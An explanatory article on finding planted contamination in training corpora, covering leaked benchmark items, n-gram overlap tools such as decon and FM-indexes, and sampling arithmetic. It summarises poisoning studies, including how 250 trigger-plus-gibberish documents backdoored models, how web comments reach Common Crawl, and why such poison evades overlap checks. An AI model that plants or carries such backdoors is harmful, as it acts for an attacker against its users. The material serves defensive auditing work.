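# Finding small planted contamination in large text corpora with n-gram overlap checks

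## What is planted contamination, and how small can it be?

Developers train a language model on a very large collection of documents, called a corpus. The collection that a finished model searches before answering is also called a corpus. Most training corpora come largely from the public web and are too large for any team of people to read, and some of the documents in them are harmful. A planted record is one of these harmful documents, whether someone added it on purpose or it got in by accident. Planted contamination is all such records in a corpus.

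The two kinds of contamination that matter here are leaked test items and poisoned documents. Leaked test items are questions, often with their answers, from a benchmark, a standard set of questions that researchers use to compare models. A model trained on the answers can repeat them, so its score rises without a matching gain in ability. This can happen by accident, for example when the corpus includes a forum thread that discusses an exam question. Poisoned documents are usually written on purpose to change what the model does. Often the change is a backdoor, which means that the model behaves normally until a certain string, the trigger, appears in its input, and then does something the attacker chose. Ordinary tests of the model seldom contain the trigger and so tend to miss the backdoor, which is one reason to look for poisoned documents in the corpus.

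An attacker can get text into a corpus without privileged access. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely a comment posted on somebody else's web page is to reach the final corpus. Of 181,857 pages scanned from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 3.4% had comment sections. In a simulation, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the step that extracts plain text from a page, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters for format, language and quality. A filter for duplicate documents made no difference to how many survived. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final corpus would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, nearly all of which would have no comment section. The estimate rests on one open filtering pipeline, and others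 may let through more or less. The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, so a planted record of this type is a page of innocent text with one short foreign passage in it.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive units of text. The units may be words, characters or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), and an auditor has to specify which. Counted in words, "Which planet has the shortest day?" contains four 3-grams, from "Which planet has" to "the shortest day". An n-gram overlap check cuts a reference text that the auditor already holds into n-grams and looks for the same n-grams in each document of the corpus. If enough of them appear in one document, the check flags it. Anybody can verify a match by reading the two passages side by side. The check detects only shared wording, so its value depends heavily on which reference text the auditor has.

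### What the auditor holds

N-gram overlap checks work about as well as they can when the checker already has a text that the planted record repeats word for word. For example, a benchmark's developer has all of its questions, and a security team that has caught a poisoned page has that page. The remaining difficulties are the size of the corpus and the clean documents that match by coincidence.

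Often, though, the text has changed by the time a model trains on it. A student may paraphrase an exam question, a website may translate it, or an attacker may vary the wording to get past a filter. Developers may also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues studied how such rewriting affects several types of poison. It removed the signal from the less natural ones, including strings of gibberish, but about two thirds of the planted claims meant to shift a model's opinions (for instance, that one car brand is better than its rival) largely kept their meaning. A rewritten claim can therefore still affect the model after losing the wording that an overlap check needs to detect it.

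The worst case is an auditor who has no reference text to search for, because attackers do not publish their poison in advance. The auditor can then only check for overlap among the corpus's own documents. This helps only to the extent that the planted records resemble one another, and some poisons share very little text.

All of these situations can occur in one corpus. A laboratory may have the exact text of its own benchmark, suspect that paraphrases of it are circulating, and be unaware of poisoned text that someone has posted.

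### The 250-document experiment

Earlier work on poisoned pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text) assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, large models are fairly safe, because even a small percentage of a huge corpus is a lot of text to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage or on the number of planted records.

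The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had identified as the best use of a given amount of computing. This came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. The eight pairings of model and corpus, each tested at three doses, made 24 configurations. They trained each configuration with three random seeds (repeat runs that differ only in chance), for a total of 72 models.

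Each poisoned document began with the opening of an ordinary text, cut off at a random point within the first 1,000 characters. A short tag followed as the trigger, and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary, which read as gibberish. The aim was to produce a model that writes gibberish whenever the tag appears in its input and otherwise behaves normally. Anthropic, one of the institutions behind the work, says this behaviour can be measured as soon as pretraining ends, whereas many others show up reliably only after further training.

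This construction is hard for an overlap check to detect. The attacker generates new gibberish for every document, so an auditor who has found one of the 250 has almost no text that would match the other 249. They all share the tag, but it is far shorter than the runs of words an auditor would normally search for. Each document's opening does produce a match, but with the clean document from which the attacker copied it.

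Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 test passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, token by token, and gibberish scores very high. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended above 200, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

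The results were similar across model sizes but not identical. In Anthropic's chart for 250 documents, the 600-million-parameter model responded last and least, with a final rise of about 240, while the three larger models finished between 400 and 520. With 500 documents, the four curves nearly coincide. The experiment didn't establish 250 as the minimum, because it tested nothing between 100 and 250. In the two largest models, the effect began to appear after training on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. It is better to treat 250 as an amount that worked, with the true threshold somewhere below it.

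The arithmetic shows how little text this is. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens, and 420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

The same 420,000 tokens make up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard 12 billion training tokens. If an attacker needed 0.1% of the largest corpus, they would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

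(The average of 1,680 looks too high for the recipe, since 900 tokens of gibberish and 1,000 characters of prose come to perhaps 1,150 tokens at the very most. The likely reason is that random fragments from one tokenizer's vocabulary break into more pieces when a different tokenizer reads them. An auditor who counts n-grams in tokens can run into the same discrepancy.)

Souly and colleagues checked the pattern in other settings. They resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and planted a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. As they varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success again followed the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter stage in which developers adapt a trained model with selected examples. Raising the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples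 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

All of these backdoors are simple, and no model exceeded 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. A backdoor may also not last. When Souly and colleagues trained the language-switching models further on examples of the correct behaviour, the backdoor weakened sharply in one model and almost disappeared in the other. The experiment therefore shows that 250 documents can backdoor a pretrained model, but not how much of the backdoor would remain in a finished product.

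### Challenges and extensions from 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to do something harder, which was to make a model that operates a computer run an attacker's command when the trigger appears. They measured success after pretraining and after each later stage of training. With 250 planted documents, the success rate was 0.0% after every later stage in all five runs, on models from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, even though the model had 32 attempts at each prompt and a single hit counted as success. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts at the end of its training.

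This is a real challenge to any reading of 250 as a universal number, but the two experiments used documents of different lengths. The documents in this one were about 200 tokens each (50,000 of them made up 0.01% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens), so 250 of them hold only about an eighth as much poisoned text as the 250 in the earlier experiment. The 2,500 documents hold slightly more than that experiment's 420,000 tokens, and they still achieved very little. Every one of these low-dose results also comes from a single run. The noise is easy to see at a fixed dose of 50,000 documents with a rare string as trigger, where success at the end of training was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% at the three model sizes, from smallest to largest. Those rates hardly look constant, but single runs cannot settle whether the number of documents needed varies with model size. The safest inference is that the number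 depends on the behaviour, and that some behaviours take far more than 250 documents. Those would be easier for an auditor to find if the auditor knew in advance which behaviour the attacker was after.

Results from fine-tuning support the emphasis on counts. Across 161 runs, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found in *SilentCall* that whether a backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. However, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

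Adding clean data can help the attacker rather than dilute the poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples alone, and it never showed the behaviour they were trying to plant. When they mixed the same 5,000 with 100,000 clean examples, the model showed the behaviour in 72% of its answers to prompts that contained the trigger. They attribute this to contrast, because clean examples of the same kind, without the trigger, let the model learn that the trigger is what matters. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated text weakened it, so a bigger web corpus does not necessarily make a poison stronger. The attack also still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples.

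The poisoned share of the corpus does matter for one kind of harm, which is general damage to the model. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse a model gets at predicting clean text when part of its training data is corrupt, but they did not measure backdoors. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, grew roughly as a power of the poisoned fraction, ε, so that Δ ≈ C·ε^a, where C and a depend on the model and the stage of training. An attacker who wants to degrade a model in general therefore has to corrupt a substantial fraction of the corpus, and an auditor can find contamination on that scale much more easily than narrow, targeted contamination.

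None of these experiments gives a minimum for leaked test items. A leak can inflate the score on one question without affecting the others, so there is no reason to expect a threshold like the one for backdoors. The number of contaminated pages can still be as small as it is for backdoors, for example when a few hundred pages reproduce a benchmark of a few hundred questions.

### A fixed count in a growing corpus

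Prevalence is the fraction of documents in a corpus that are planted. If harm depends on the number of planted documents rather than their prevalence, an auditor can't ignore very low prevalence, because adding clean documents lowers it without reducing the harm. Each time the corpus doubles, the auditor has to search twice as many documents for the same few hundred planted ones, and twice as many clean documents might match by accident.

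As a running example, suppose that a hypothetical corpus of one billion documents contains 250 planted ones. Prevalence is then 250 ÷ 1,000,000,000, or 2.5 in 10 million, which is one planted document in every 4 million. At 1,000 tokens per document, the corpus would hold a trillion tokens, about four times the largest corpus that Souly and colleagues used, so the example assumes that the pattern they found holds beyond the range they tested. The example uses 250 because that many planted documents did harm in at least one careful experiment, but every calculation also works with other counts.

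For each document that an overlap check reads, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The check flags it | The check does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted record | Found | Missed |
| Clean record | False flag | Correctly passed |

Sensitivity is the probability that the check flags a planted record it has read. It depends only on the top row. If a check reads all 250 planted records and flags 200 of them, its observed sensitivity is 80%. The false-positive rate is the probability that the check flags a clean record it has read, and it depends only on the bottom row. In the running example that row holds 999,999,750 documents, so even a very low rate may produce many false flags.

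Precision is the share of flagged records that are planted, so its calculation uses both rows of the left-hand column. It matters most to the person who reviews the flags. Unlike sensitivity and the false-positive rate, precision depends on prevalence as well as on the check, so a check can have excellent precision on a small test set where half the documents are planted and very poor precision on the web.

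Power is a property of the whole audit. It is the probability that the audit reports contamination when a stated amount is present, such as 250 records in a billion. An audit with 95% power against that amount would fail to report the contamination one time in twenty. High sensitivity does not guarantee high power, because an audit that checks only part of the corpus may not check any planted records.

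## How does an overlap check work, and can it cover a whole corpus?

Auditors can check a whole corpus by building an index that lists n-grams and where each one occurs. Comparing every reference text with every document would take far too long, since a thousand benchmark questions and a billion documents make a trillion pairs. An auditor can either index the reference text and look up each document's n-grams in a single pass through the corpus, or index the corpus and look up the reference text's n-grams.

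### Indexing the reference text

Benchmarks are tiny compared with a training corpus, so an index of their n-grams fits in memory. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a simple version used for a web-scale training dataset. Its developers lower-cased the benchmark text, removed very common English words and cut the rest into 13-grams. They then removed boilerplate such as exam instructions, along with any 13-gram that also appears in a benchmark's training questions, so that the index held only wording specific to the test questions. A scan has to normalise each document in the same way, or a difference in capitalisation could make it miss a copy.

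Programs usually store each n-gram as a hash, which is a number computed from its text. The same n-gram always gives the same hash, and looking up a number is faster than comparing strings. Two different n-grams can share a hash by accident, but this is very rare. A 64-bit hash has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values. If an index held ten million n-grams and a scan made a trillion lookups, the expected number of accidental matches would be

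10^7 × 10^12 ÷ (1.8 × 10^19) ≈ 0.5.

Almost every false flag therefore comes from a clean document that really does share wording with the reference text.

### How decon scores a match

A single shared n-gram is weak evidence, so a check also needs a rule for deciding how much overlap is enough. Decon, an open tool from the Allen Institute for AI, uses one well-documented rule. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes the tool.

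decon splits each benchmark item into a question, an answer and a passage (the text that a reading-comprehension question asks about). Every item has a question, but it may lack an answer or a passage. The index maps each n-gram to the items that contain it. Nearly all lookups fail, because most n-grams on the web appear in no benchmark, so Ettinger and colleagues designed the index to reject those as fast as possible.

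To save more time, decon looks up n-grams at a fixed interval of tokens, called the stride, instead of looking up every one in a document. When it gets a hit, it stops skipping and works outwards in both directions, one token at a time. It starts with the set of items that contain the n-gram that hit, and checks at each step which of them also contain the next one. It drops an item after 11 misses, and stops when no items are left or it reaches the edge of the document.

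Allowing some misses lets decon keep matching through small edits. With 5-grams, one substituted token breaks five n-grams. If misses add up over the whole expansion, as the description implies, decon can continue past two isolated substitutions but will stop at the third.

Some n-grams in benchmarks are so common in ordinary text that a match on one rarely leads to a real copy. Ettinger and colleagues call these hot n-grams. When decon hits one, it moves forward one token at a time until it reaches either an n-gram with no match or a less common match. It expands only around the less common match.

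The overlap score for a question is the weighted share of its distinct n-grams that decon found in that stretch of the document:

overlap = (total weight of the n-grams found) ÷ (total weight of all the question's n-grams).

The weight is the inverse document frequency, usually the logarithm of the ratio of the total number of reference texts to the number that contain the n-gram. N-grams that occur in fewer texts get a higher weight, so a match on distinctive wording counts for more than a match on a stock phrase.

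Ettinger and colleagues also want to require a closer match for short texts than for long ones, but their printed formula does the reverse. It leaves the overlap unchanged for matches up to a length of 20, then reduces it gradually, and from a length of 50 multiplies it by 0.8, which makes long matches harder to flag. The setting for the starting point is named "perfect_match_decay_start", which suggests that the factor is meant to lower the overlap that decon requires, from a perfect match for short texts to 80% for long ones. Anyone who rebuilds the tool from the report should check this in the code.

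If the question matches well enough, decon also scores the answer and passage, if the item has them. For an item with all three parts, the question makes up 70% of the final score, the answer 20% and the passage 10%. Without a passage, the question counts for 75% and the answer for 25%. Passages count for little because they often come from reference works that many clean documents quote. Short questions are weaker evidence than long ones, so decon moves some of their weight to the other parts. It multiplies the question's weight by 0.5 + 0.5 × N/20, where N is the number of distinct n-grams in the question, or by 1 if N is 20 or more. A further penalty lowers the score of short items unless the match is perfect.

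### An example by hand

Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 items includes the question "Which planet has the shortest day?", with the answer "Jupiter". To keep the arithmetic small, n and the stride are both three words. A web page reads: "Quiz night: which planet has the shortest day? Answer: Jupiter, at about ten hours."

The first lookup, "quiz night which", misses. The next, "planet has the", hits. decon then expands left, adding "which planet has", and right, adding "has the shortest" and "the shortest day". The remaining n-grams all miss, and decon reaches both edges of the page before it counts 11 misses.

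For comparison, a second page asks which planet has the *longest* day. The counts in the second column are invented, and the weights are natural logarithms.

| 3-gram in the question | Items that contain it | Weight | "Shortest day" page | "Longest day" page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| which planet has | 10 | 4.6 | Found | Found |
| planet has the | 10 | 4.6 | Found | Found |
| has the shortest | 5 | 5.3 | Found | Absent |
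| the shortest day | 1 | 6.9 | Found | Absent |

The overlap is 1 for the copy and 9.2 ÷ 21.4 = 0.43 for the other page. The second value is a little lower than the unweighted share of one half because the two n-grams missing from that page are the more distinctive ones.

The question has only four n-grams, so decon multiplies its weight of 0.75 by 0.6, which gives 0.45. If the answer gets the remaining weight, 0.55, the copy scores 0.45 + 0.55 = 1. The "longest day" page scores 0.45 × 0.43 = 0.19 for the question, and would reach only 0.74 even if "Jupiter" appeared nearby. The threshold is 0.8 in the sample settings in *Contamination Detection*, the guide to a Python version of decon, so decon would flag the copy and pass the other page. The sample settings also use 5-grams, counted in tokens, whereas *K2-Horizon* (2026) uses 8-grams to require a longer match.

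A page that repeats the question without its answer is harder to detect. Ettinger and colleagues write that a strong match on an informative question is enough for a flag, but also that the answer must appear near the question for question-and-answer items. With the ordinary weights, a perfect question match alone scores 0.75, just under the sample threshold. To find bare questions, an auditor could index the questions on their own, because decon gives a question the full weight when an item has no other parts.

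Errors can also arise in preparing the reference text. The first version of decon failed to remove SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension benchmark, because of a preprocessing error. It also mishandled DROP, another such benchmark, whose short questions make little sense without their passages. Ettinger and colleagues introduced separate scores for questions, answers and passages to fix such cases.

### The cost of skipping

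A stride makes a scan faster but can cause it to step over a short copy. Suppose that a document contains a copied span of L tokens. The span holds

m = L − n + 1

n-grams, which start at m consecutive positions. With a stride of s, decon looks at one position in every s, so any s consecutive positions include exactly one that it checks. If m is at least s, a hit is certain. In terms of length, this means

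L ≥ n + s − 1.

If the span is shorter than that, the result depends on where it happens to fall. Of the s equally likely alignments between the span and the lookups, m produce a hit, so the probability is

(L − n + 1) ÷ s.

A span shorter than n contains no complete n-gram, so it can never produce a hit. In the quiz example, the span's length L is 6 and n is 3, so the span contains four n-grams. A stride of three always checks at least one of them, but a stride of eight would miss all four half the time.

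Ettinger and colleagues say only that decon checks "non-overlapping intervals", which puts the stride at n or more. The probabilities below are for 5-grams.

| Length of the copied span | Stride of 5 | Stride of 20 | Stride of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tokens | 80% | 20% | 8% |
| 20 tokens | 100% | 80% | 32% |
| 37 tokens | 100% | 100% | 66% |

The last row is close to the average length of the comments that Graf and colleagues inserted into web pages. If the auditor counts n-grams in words, any stride up to 33 is certain to hit an exact copy of a 37-word comment. At a stride of 50, the scan would read all 250 pages containing such a comment but hit only about 165 of the comments. The roughly 85 misses would lower the check's sensitivity. Edits make misses even more likely, since each substituted word removes up to n of the span's n-grams.

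These figures are upper limits on what decon would flag, because a hit only starts the expansion and the score must still pass the threshold. The auditor can remove the loss by setting the stride to 1. This multiplies the number of lookups by s, but the total time rises by less than that because the computer has to read and tokenize every document at any stride. For planted text of only a few dozen words, a short stride is worth the extra computing.

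### Indexing the corpus

If the check indexes the reference text, each new reference text requires another pass over the corpus. A security team that expects to find new poisons regularly may do better to index the corpus once and then search it for any string. The classic index for this is a suffix array.

A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of a text. A suffix array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes in alphabetical order. For the word "banana", with positions counted from 0 and an end mark (!) that sorts before every letter, the order is as follows.

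| Row | Suffix | Starting position | Letter just before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ! | 6 | a |
| 1 | a! | 5 | n |
| 2 | ana! | 3 | n |
| 3 | anana! | 1 | b |
| 4 | banana! | 0 | ! |
| 5 | na! | 4 | a |
| 6 | nana! | 2 | a |

Every occurrence of a string is the beginning of some suffix, and alphabetical order puts those suffixes next to each other. The suffixes that begin with "ana" are in rows 2 and 3, so "ana" occurs twice, at positions 3 and 1. A program can find those rows by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a text of a trillion characters.

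For texts of up to a trillion bytes, a suffix array needs five bytes per position, so the array and the text together take up six times the disk space of the corpus. The FM-index, which biologists use to search genomes, is far smaller. It stores only a sample of the starting positions, along with a compressed copy of the Burrows-Wheeler transform, which is the column of letters that precede the sorted suffixes. The original text doesn't have to be kept, because a program can rebuild it from the index.

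An FM-index search works through the string backwards. Let C(c) be the number of characters in the text that sort before the letter c, and let rank(c, i) be the number of times c appears in the last column above row i. If the suffixes that begin with some string occupy the rows from i up to but not including j, then those that begin with c followed by that string occupy the rows from

C(c) + rank(c, i) up to but not including C(c) + rank(c, j).

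To find "ana", the search starts with all seven rows, 0 to 7. The final "a" narrows this to 1 to 4, since one character (the end mark) sorts before "a" and the column contains three of them. Adding "n" gives 5 to 7, and adding the first "a" gives 2 to 4, which means rows 2 and 3 again. The number of steps depends on the length of the search string, not the size of the corpus. To locate a match, the program follows the same column back through the text until it reaches a row whose position it has stored, then adds the number of steps it took to that position.

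### Infini-gram mini

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, applied the FM-index to ordinary text on a much larger scale than anyone had before. They indexed 45.6 terabytes: two open training datasets (the Pile and DCLM-baseline) and three Common Crawl web crawls from early 2025. They indexed the text as bytes and divided the corpora into 75 parts, or shards. This took 49.8 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors and two terabytes of memory. With 75 such machines in parallel, it would have taken about 19 hours. The index is 0.44 times the size of the corpus because they stored one in every 32 starting positions. Storing almost none would have reduced it to 0.26 times but made searches slower.

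Counting the occurrences of a 50-byte string in DCLM-baseline, which has 16.7 terabytes of text, took 1.7 seconds on average, and rebuilding 3,000 bytes around a match took 4.5 seconds. The index supports only exact, case-sensitive searches, so a changed capital letter or an extra space prevents a match. It is also impractical for finding documents that contain two separate strings.

Xu and colleagues used the index to test 24 benchmarks for leaks. They took up to 1,000 test items from each and cut every item into 50-character substrings, one starting at each word. They calculated the share of each item's substrings that occur in the corpus. They called an item clean if the share was below 20%, suspicious from 20% to just under 80%, and dirty at 80% or above. For most benchmarks they tested the question, but for reading comprehension they tested the passage.

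The table gives the percentage of dirty items in each benchmark, for the two datasets and two of the crawls. HLE, LiveCodeBench, HellaSwag and WinoGrande had no dirty items in any of these datasets or crawls.

| Benchmark | Subject | Pile | DCLM-baseline | Crawl 2025-05 | Crawl 2025-08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 5.9 | 16.2 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
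| BigBenchHard | Reasoning | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| AGIEval | Reasoning | 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| GPQA | Science | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| AIME-2024 | Mathematics | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 7.8 |
| MGSM | Mathematics | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval and HumanEval+ | Code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
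| SWE-bench | Code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| MBPP | Code | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Common sense | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| ARC-Easy | Common sense | 1.5 | 32.3 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| CSQA | Common sense | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| OpenbookQA | Common sense | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 30.2 |
| Social IQa | Common sense | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| CoQA | Reading | 8.0 | 18.4 | 7.4 | 8.8 |
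| SQuAD | Reading | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |

Some of these figures are less exact than they look. Xu and colleagues report 5.5% for GSM8K in the 2025-05 crawl, but their raw counts give 7.6%. The 10% for AIME-2024 is three questions out of 30. The cut-off also matters, since 341 of the 1,000 HellaSwag items in DCLM-baseline were suspicious but none were dirty.

SQuAD's rate, 40.1%, is the highest but also the hardest to interpret. Its passages come from Wikipedia, so a corpus may contain a passage without containing the benchmark. decon gives passages very little weight for this reason, whereas Xu and colleagues tested SQuAD on its passages alone. Part of the SQuAD rate may therefore come from Wikipedia text that was on the web before the benchmark existed. The rates for MMLU and ARC are based on the questions themselves, so they are better evidence of leaked items.

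The rates also don't measure how many documents are contaminated. A substring counts if it occurs anywhere in the corpus, so one page could make hundreds of items dirty, and in principle an item could be dirty because of fragments on several different pages. To remove the leaked text, an auditor would have to retrieve the documents that contain the matches.

Xu and colleagues retrieved one passage for each dirty item by picking the item's rarest substring and taking 400 characters of context on either side. They then had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sort the matches into four types.

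| What the corpus contains | Pile | DCLM-baseline | Crawl 2025-05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and the exact answer | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
| The question, with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| The question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Unrelated text (a false positive) | 3.1% | 1% | 3% |

The false positives came from very short questions. One was "Where do you buy vegetables?", which appeared in a set of unrelated English sentences. At 28 characters, it is too short for a 50-character substring, so the check presumably searched for the whole question.

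False matches made up only 1% to 3% of the flagged benchmark items. This share is not the false-positive rate, and it would not apply to an audit that flags documents. The judge was a language model that saw about 850 characters per item, so it would have recorded an answer further down the page as missing. The columns add up to between 96.6% and 98.2%, so 1.8% to 3.4% of the items are unaccounted for.

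The retrieved pages show that some benchmarks took their questions from the web, while other items leaked when a blog post or paper quoted them as examples. Most of the GSM8K matches came from a single derived dataset, whose makers had put mistakes into the solutions to test whether models could spot them. None of these leaks looks like the work of an attacker, but an overlap check would find an attacker's verbatim copy in the same way.

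### What a full scan costs

*Contamination Detection* includes the log of a decon run over 5,162,084 web documents, about 30 gigabytes of text. Building the index of benchmarks took 39 seconds and the scan took 176 seconds, or 34 microseconds per document. At that speed, the running example's one billion documents would take

1,000,000,000 × 0.000034 seconds = 34,000 seconds,

or about nine and a half hours. The guide does not specify the machine, and a scan would slow down with longer documents, a shorter stride or more matches. Still, there is a lot of room before the time becomes a problem, and an auditor can divide the documents among as many machines as are available.

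Developers already run processing jobs of this size for other purposes. To prepare web text for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues filtered 252.6 billion documents by length, language and quality, which took about 1,030 machine-hours and cost about $11,300. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion documents. At 34 microseconds per document, a decon scan of those would take 92 hours and cost about $1,000, assuming a similar machine at the same hourly price. They estimate that training their largest model cost $2.75 million.

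Which kind of index takes less time overall depends on how many searches the auditor will make. At the speed in the guide's log, decon would get through DCLM-baseline in about 27 hours, whereas Xu and colleagues needed 12.6 days to index it. But once that index exists, searching for a newly discovered 200-character poison takes roughly 30 searches of 1.7 seconds each, or under a minute. A benchmark of 1,000 questions with 30 substrings each would take more than 14 hours if the searches ran one after another. decon would check the whole benchmark in its single pass and, unlike the FM-index, would ignore differences in capitalization and punctuation.

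Full scans can also find very sparse contamination. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a training dataset, reports running decon over about 62 million documents and finding 243 that overlapped with benchmarks, or 3.9 per million. The paper calls this rate negligible, but 243 is almost as many documents as the 250 that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The paper also claims that the data is free of contamination. The scan does not establish this, because nobody knows how many leaked items it missed, and it would have missed reworded ones in particular.

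Computing power therefore does not prevent a full scan when the auditor has the reference text and access to the corpus. Access is often the bigger obstacle for anyone outside the laboratory, since many developers do not publish their training data. Even developers who can scan everything may choose not to. Ettinger and colleagues used decon only on the data for the later stages of pretraining (a 100-billion-token mix and a set of long documents), and left out the nearly six trillion tokens of the main stage. They chose the later stages because earlier research suggests that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. This is a sensible priority for leaked test items but offers little protection against backdoors, which Souly and colleagues planted with documents scattered throughout pretraining.

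## How many records must be checked to find a planted one?

Some audits cannot cover a whole corpus. An outside researcher may have access to only part of it, and having a person or a large language model read each document costs far more than looking up n-grams. The auditor then must draw a random sample and hope it includes a planted record. Financial auditors call this discovery sampling. They usually expect the whole inventory to be in order, as *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling* explains, and a single defective item often triggers further action. Veterinary officials face the same problem when they test part of a herd to show that the whole herd is free of a disease.

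### The chance of including a planted record

If a fraction p of the corpus is planted, a document drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − p. All m documents in a sample are clean with probability (1 − p)^m, so the sample contains at least one planted record with probability

1 − (1 − p)^m.

FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), a planning table from the US food-safety inspectorate, rests on this formula. For a 95% chance, (1 − p)^m has to equal 0.05, which means that m = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). At a violation rate of 1%, that comes to 299 samples. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small,

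m ≈ 3 ÷ p.

In the running example, with 250 planted documents in a billion, the auditor must check 3 ÷ 0.00000025 = 12,000,000 documents, or 1.2% of the corpus.

This prevalence formula treats the draws as independent, as if the auditor put each document back before drawing the next. A real audit doesn't read the same document twice, and that makes a difference once the sample is a large part of the corpus. It is then better to start from the planted records. If the sampling fraction is f, each of the K planted records has probability f of being in the sample, and the chance that at least one of them is there is about

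1 − (1 − f)^K.

For 250 planted records, this fraction formula also gives 1.2%. For five planted records in a billion documents, it gives 45%, whereas the prevalence formula gives 60%. *Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012) restricts the prevalence formula to samples smaller than 10% of the population and uses the fraction formula for larger ones.

The fraction formula is also an approximation, because it assumes that one planted record's absence from the sample has no effect on the others. In fact a sample has a fixed size, so each record left out makes it slightly more likely that the others are in. In a corpus of N documents, a sample of m misses the first planted record with probability (N − m) ÷ N. If it does, it misses the second with probability (N − m − 1) ÷ (N − 1), and so on. The exact chance of missing all K is

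(N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − m − K + 1)/(N − K + 1).

This is the hypergeometric probability of drawing no planted records. It matters only in small collections, such as a folder of 20 documents with five planted, where the three calculations give different answers.

| Calculation | Chance that a sample of 10 includes a planted document | Documents needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
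| Prevalence formula | 94.4% | 11 |
| Fraction formula | 96.9% | 10 |
| Exact hypergeometric | 98.4% | 9 |

Popa and Rivest (2007), with a colleague at Northeastern University, derived a shortcut for election officials who have only a pocket calculator. For a desired probability c, the sample size is

m = (N − (K − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/K)), rounded up.

In the folder example, this gives 18 × 0.451 = 8.1, which rounds up to nine documents and matches the exact answer. In the running example, the correction (K − 1)/2 changes the sample size by one or two documents out of 12 million, so an auditor of a web corpus can ignore it.

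### Allowing for a check that misses some records

So far the auditor has recognised every planted record in the sample. If the check has sensitivity s, an audit finds a planted record only when the sample includes it and the check flags it, which has probability s × f. The power of the audit is then about

1 − (1 − sf)^K.

The required sample is proportional to 1/s, where s is the sensitivity of the check. The running example requires checking 14.9 million documents at 80% sensitivity and 23.8 million at 50%.

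The table gives the share of a large corpus that an auditor must read for a 95% chance of each result.

| Planted records | Finding at least one, perfect check | Finding at least one, sensitivity of 50% | Reading all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Impossible | 95% |
| 5 | 45% | 90% | 98.98% |
| 25 | 11.3% | 22.6% | 99.8% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 99.98% |
| 2,500 | 0.12% | 0.24% | 99.998% |

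In a full scan, f is 1, so the power is 1 − (1 − s)^K. With five planted records and a sensitivity of 40%, a full scan has only a 92% chance of finding at least one of them.

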